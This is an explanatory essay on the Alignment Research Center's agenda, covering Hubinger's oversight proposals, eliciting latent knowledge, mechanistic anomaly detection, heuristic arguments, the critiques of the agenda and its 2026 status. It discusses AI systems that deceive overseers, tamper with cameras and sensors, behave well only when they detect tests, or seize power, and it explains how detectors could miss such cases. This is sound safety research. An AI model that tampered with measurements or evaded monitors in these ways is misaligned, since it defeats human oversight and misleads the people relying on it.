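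Hubinger's penalty multiplies the probability that the description comes true by the probability that the model then behaves unacceptably. If a situation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of arising and the model would behave unacceptably in a fifth of such cases, the result is 1 in 5,000. "Unacceptable" is narrower than "bad", since honest mistakes and failures to do anything interesting are both acceptable.

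A good record in training is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose every step has the same unknown chance of being acceptable, and all values of that chance are equally likely at the start. After m acceptable steps in training, the probability of at least one unacceptable step in n steps of use is

n / (m + n + 1).

With a million steps of each, that is about one half. It falls to about 1% if the developers use the model for only 10,000 steps, and even this assumes that use looks exactly like training.

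The overseer in this scheme is a person working with the model's own help, as in amplification. Hubinger treated informed oversight as a way to check the internals of a model that other methods had trained to give good answers. He took the requirement that the overseer know more than the model from Christiano's work on universality, but applied it mainly to questions about the model's own structure. The overseer may be unsure, and a model too opaque to judge fails the check. The hardest condition to meet is therefore that some useful model must be transparent enough to pass.

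Hubinger's list of what transparency tools should provide includes facts that a model uses but doesn't state in its output. These are very close to what ARC later called latent knowledge. Christiano was mentoring him at OpenAI, so they probably discussed the idea, though the post doesn't show which of them had it first.

A year later, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compared designs that use such an overseer in different ways. Nine of the 11 have transparency tools, intermittent oversight or relaxed adversarial training in their names. With intermittent oversight, a person helped by an earlier version of the model inspects the current one at intervals. With relaxed adversarial training, the model trains partly on the result of the inspection.

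Hubinger doubted that inspection after training would catch a model that was actively deceiving its overseers, so he wanted the checks to start before any deception began. He also suggested checking for some simpler property that rules out deception. But both designs depend on tools that can show an overseer what a computation is doing, and neither document provides such tools.

### The usual reason for a picture

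In 2021, ARC's favourite idea for eliciting latent knowledge had been to examine why a reporter's answers are consistent. Within a year it was working on almost nothing else. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which Christiano wrote in November 2022 about joint work with Mark Xu, applies the idea directly to the predictor. For the vault, the method has four steps:

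1. Collect cases in which the cameras show the diamond and the diamond really is there.
2. Explain, from the predictor's weights, why it predicts such a specific pattern in these cases. Millions of pixels form a diamond, the views from different angles fit together, and the diamond looks the same from one frame to the next.
3. Take a new plan for which the predictor also forecasts a picture of the diamond, and check whether the same explanation accounts for it.
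4. If it doesn't, treat the plan as suspect.

Suppose the explanation for why the video keeps showing a diamond is that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. A robber then swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The picture doesn't change, but the explanation no longer applies, because the arrangement of atoms wasn't stable. The picture now looks the same because the robber studied the diamond and made a fake that reflects light in the same way.

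Even a replica that matched the diamond atom for atom would fail the test. Atoms in a diamond normally stay in place because small disturbances can't move them. Swapping in the replica is a very large disturbance that happens to leave the same arrangement. Christiano thought that if the diamond stays on camera for the normal reason, one might as well say that nobody has stolen it.

With this method, people only have to supply the trusted cases. They don't have to find the variable for "diamond" in the predictor or translate anything into human terms. The explanation can be in terms that no person understands, since a program does the comparing. The method also has no reporter that could learn to imitate human answers. However, its result is less informative, because it can show that a case is unusual but not that the diamond is gone.

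Neyman's *Heuristic Arguments* gives a real case with the same structure. Researchers at OpenAI tried to train a robot arm to grasp a ball, but the arm learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the ball.

### Which reasons count as usual

A diamond can appear on camera for many reasons, and the explanation of the trusted cases will include all of them. It may even include tampering, because a predictor can assign tampering a small probability when none took place. Nobody knows in advance which parts of the explanation are bad.

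Christiano's answer was to choose a number ε that is larger than the total share of bad reasons in the trusted cases. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of those cases could then be the complete set of good ones. A new case passes only if every such set explains it. Here are two illustrative vaults, with ε = 0.1%:

| Why the diamond appears on camera | First vault | Second vault |
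|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% | 99.94% |
| A lock stops a robber | 9.99% | 0.05% |
| Someone tampers with the camera | 0.01% | 0.01% |

In the first vault, a set of reasons must include the first two to reach 99.9%, but it can leave out tampering. The test therefore accepts a plan that relies on the lock and flags one that relies on tampering. In the second vault, the first reason is enough by itself, so a set can leave out the lock, and the test also flags a plan that relies on the lock.

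The sets also have to be fairly coarse. If a set could leave out any individual case, it could always leave out the new one, and the test would flag everything.

The second vault shows the more serious difficulty, which is that a clever new defence is as unfamiliar as a faked picture if the trusted cases include no robberies. In the forum discussion of *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the commenter Vaniver argued that in the typical important case, people want something done for unusual reasons. Filan, who interviewed Xu in 2023, also counted the link between anomalies and bad behaviour among the core problems.

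Christiano's proposed repair adds a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. After a successful defence, the camera and the plate both look normal because the diamond is still there. After a theft, they both look normal only if someone fakes each reading. The method would look for the usual common cause of the two normal readings, which is the diamond being safe, and accept new ways of bringing it about.

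The robber's decision to fake both readings is also a common cause of them. But the trusted cases hardly depend on that link, so an explanation can account for them without it. That explanation covers each faked reading separately but not why the two agree, so the test flags the case. This is more specific than the older suggestion that a system should look for "the cause" of a picture, because the second sensor rules out some possible causes. Christiano thought the repair was plausible but set it aside until ARC had a definition of "explanation".

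### Arguments that fall short of proof

Nobody can expect to prove that a large network's predictions will show a stable diamond. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) looks for a standard weaker than proof. It starts by treating two quantities as independent unless someone gives a reason not to. The resulting estimate can be wrong, and a further argument can correct it.

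Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. There are 78,498 primes below a million, so a random number in that range is prime with probability 0.0785. If n and n + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime with probability 0.0785², or about 0.0062, which gives an estimate of 6,162 twin prime pairs below a million.

Whether n is prime and whether n + 2 is prime aren't independent, because the two numbers are either both odd or both even. They are both odd half the time, whereas independence would imply a quarter. Correcting for this doubles the estimate to 12,324. Both numbers avoid being multiples of 3 a third of the time, whereas independence would imply four ninths. Correcting for this multiplies the estimate by ¾, which reduces it to 9,243. The same correction for 5, 7 and all larger primes gives 8,136. The true number is 8,169.

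This argument doesn't prove anything about twin primes, and mathematicians still don't know whether there are infinitely many. Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), notes that such arguments are common in number theory. Paul Erdős and Stanisław Ulam published one for Fermat's last theorem in 1971, more than 20 years before anyone proved it. But there had been very little work on writing down the rules for them. Christiano and colleagues posed the open problem of finding a procedure that accepts good corrections and isn't misled by spurious ones.

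Suppose the vault's camera looks right in 90% of trusted cases, the pressure plate looks right in 90%, and both look right in 90%. If they were independent, both would look right in only 81%. An explanation has to account for the other nine percentage points, and it can do so by saying that both sensors depend on whether the diamond is there. If both look right in a new case for some other reason, this explanation doesn't cover that case.

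The Alignment Research Center (ARC) needed a definition of an explanation, a way to find explanations, and a way to check whether they cover a new case for its plan to work. In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, ARC named finding explanations as the main technical risk, because there was no simple reason to expect it to be possible. ARC expected significant progress on the other two parts within six months.

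### Tests on models people can check

Christiano recommended testing anomaly detection before attempting the full 2021 problem, because existing models already pose hard versions of anomaly detection but not of the full problem. One test he suggested uses a small grid containing a diamond on a pressure plate, two cameras that report colours, and rocks that a robot can push around. After 200 steps, a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the edge. The task is to tell whether the sensors read normally because the diamond stayed put or because other objects have taken its place.

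He expected puzzles like this to be easy if researchers trained a classifier on labels, since a human simulator would have no advantage there. Solving them is informative only if the method uses no labels for the tampered cases.

In 2023, Fabien Roger, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues built a benchmark for detecting measurement tampering, with four sets of text problems. Each problem includes several measurements of whether something happened. When all the measurements look good, a detector has to decide whether the thing really happened or the measurements were tampered with. Their methods beat simple baselines on most of the sets but were well short of perfect.

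Other tests used the models that answer correctly for Alice and make systematic mistakes for Bob. A detector learns what the model's internals look like on trusted cases, then must flag cases where the model works differently. After strong early results, EleutherAI, a research group, tried methods that use more of the model's mechanism. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that none of these consistently beat simpler methods that use only activations. Detectors did better when they evaluated cases in batches, and did very well on many tasks but not all.

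*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tried many kinds of features and scoring rules. Detectors separated the two kinds of behaviour well on some tasks, but no single detector worked well on all of them. This is a serious limitation because someone who doesn't know what kind of failure to expect can't choose the right detector for it. One motive the paper gives is that a model might learn to exploit flattery when its supervisors don't realise that flattery affects them.

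These results are little evidence for or against ARC's own proposal. A detector that compares activations finds cases that look different inside the model, whereas ARC wanted to find cases that a particular explanation doesn't cover. An honest answer about an unfamiliar subject can also look different inside the model. Unless the experimenters vary the names, a detector can also succeed on the Alice and Bob models just by detecting an unfamiliar name. The EleutherAI researchers hadn't tested their detectors against someone trying to fool them.

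### From anomalies to rare failures

ARC later put more effort into another use of explanations, estimating how often a model would do something catastrophic. If the true rate is one in a billion, a million test runs will probably include no catastrophes. Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* reports that methods using a model's internals beat running the model on random inputs, and that the team then moved to smaller networks with random weights.

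The Alignment Research Center (ARC) conjectured a "matching sampling principle", which holds that anything one can estimate by running a random network on samples can be estimated at least as well by analysing the network. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by Michael Winer of ARC, describes an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple type of network by analysing it. The algorithm works out the statistics of each layer's activations from those of the layer before, and needs less computation than sampling for the same accuracy.

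Winer illustrates the difference between the two approaches with prime factors. Each number below 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If 600 of 1,000 checked numbers score +1 and 400 score −1, sampling gives an estimate of 200/1,000, or 0.2. The mechanistic approach starts from an estimate of zero and treats the unchecked numbers as unrelated to the checked ones, so the estimate moves only to 200/2³⁰, or about 0.0000002.

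The second estimate leaves out a pattern that might be real, and anyone who thinks it is real has to argue for it. That would be too cautious for most purposes, but it makes more sense for a model that may behave well in tests because it detects them, since its behaviour there is poor evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

ARC's approach resembles Hubinger's 2019 penalty, which also depended on the probability of unacceptable behaviour in situations that nobody can produce. An overseer was supposed to judge that probability for Hubinger's penalty, whereas ARC wants to calculate it from the model's weights and then train the model to lower it.

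### Facts that have no explanation

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its plans. His *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) starts with the example of a language model that completes "Barack" with "Obama". The full explanation would involve American history, which isn't in the model, so an explanation of the model has to accept the pairing as a brute fact. But if "the model behaves nicely when asked to" also counts as a brute fact, the explanation is useless for safety. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which facts an explanation may leave unexplained.

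He also worried that the search could waste effort on explanations the model had never learned. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. A search rewarded for deeper explanations could work on rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the part of the model that matters. He thought the search should be limited to the model's own knowledge, but he couldn't see how to define that. Christiano had the same difficulty in 2019, when he tried to say which beliefs one can reasonably attribute to a computation.

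A third objection is that goals often provide the only concise explanation of an observation. For example, people expect to find food in a shop because competent employees want to stock the shelves. Similarly, the explanation for the vault would be that a competent AI wants the cameras to show the diamond. That explanation holds whether the AI protects the diamond or tampers with the cameras, so a detector built to tell the two apart could not rely on it.

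Matolcsi also expected many false alarms. If the robber and the defender both use technology that never appeared in the trusted cases, an honest defence might look as strange as a fake. ARC's further idea for such cases was that tampering is fragile. If half of a tampering plan is removed, one camera may show the diamond and another an empty pedestal, whereas removing half of an honest plan may let the diamond be stolen, but the cameras will agree about it. But if the robber is tampering with the cameras and the AI is protecting them, removing half of the AI's work also makes the cameras disagree, and ARC had no solution to that.

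The Alignment Research Center published the critique on its own site and recommended it to readers. One of the center's researchers replied that a formal framework for heuristic arguments would probably be useful even if the larger plan changed. He first thought the framework might not need brute facts from the world. After discussing it with others, he agreed with Matolcsi that any realistic application would need them, because any model worth worrying about learns from real data.

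ARC had once expected to accept some facts about pure computation as brute facts, without explanation, such as that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. In a longer reply in 2026, ARC says it now wants to explain everything that follows from the computation alone, and accepts brute facts only about the data. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is a simple fact of this kind. The claim that the model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search that prefers simple facts shouldn't adopt it as a brute fact.

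ARC also no longer plans to ration effort between questions. It hopes to learn one explanation during training, roughly the size of the model, and use it for any typical question. The reply acknowledges that this makes the plan more ambitious and moves the difficulty to its earlier steps. It mostly agrees with Matolcsi about goals. If an AI builds another AI to do the job, ARC's methods don't guarantee that the second AI is aligned.

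This answers the objection about brute facts better than the 2025 version did, but only if someone can find such explanations. Matolcsi wrote that he was no longer close enough to the work to respond in detail.

### ARC's position in 2026

Christiano returned to ARC in 2026 as executive director. In *Returning to ARC* he describes the programme as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon, so gradient descent could find explanations for the networks it produces. He gives the second bet less than even odds, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

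He also says that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard. Its test cases include networks with a few hundred parameters, one of which has to find the second-largest number in a list. A commenter claimed to have worked out the accuracy of a 432-parameter network exactly from its weights, but the code was private. ARC says it has opened a public contest to improve its estimates for networks with random weights. Christiano thinks that if the approach fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

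Anomaly detection has become an optional part of the plan. Winer writes that it is "mostly on the back burner", that nobody has turned it into a precise mathematical conjecture, and that he couldn't begin to say how it would work. Some of his colleagues are more optimistic. Christiano still believes that explanations could help define a goal in terms of what causes people's observations, but says ARC hasn't spent much time on this recently.

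This mostly does not address the original question about the vault. In a discussion of the post, someone asked what an explanation of a chess program would reveal if the program stopped trying to win. Christiano answered that the explanation would never contain the word "trying", but that the estimated chance of winning would fall. For a system that might seize power, one could similarly estimate the chance that an investigation would find something horribly wrong. He added that this fails if the investigation would find nothing, and that researchers would then have to return to the problem of referring to the causes of observations rather than the observations themselves.
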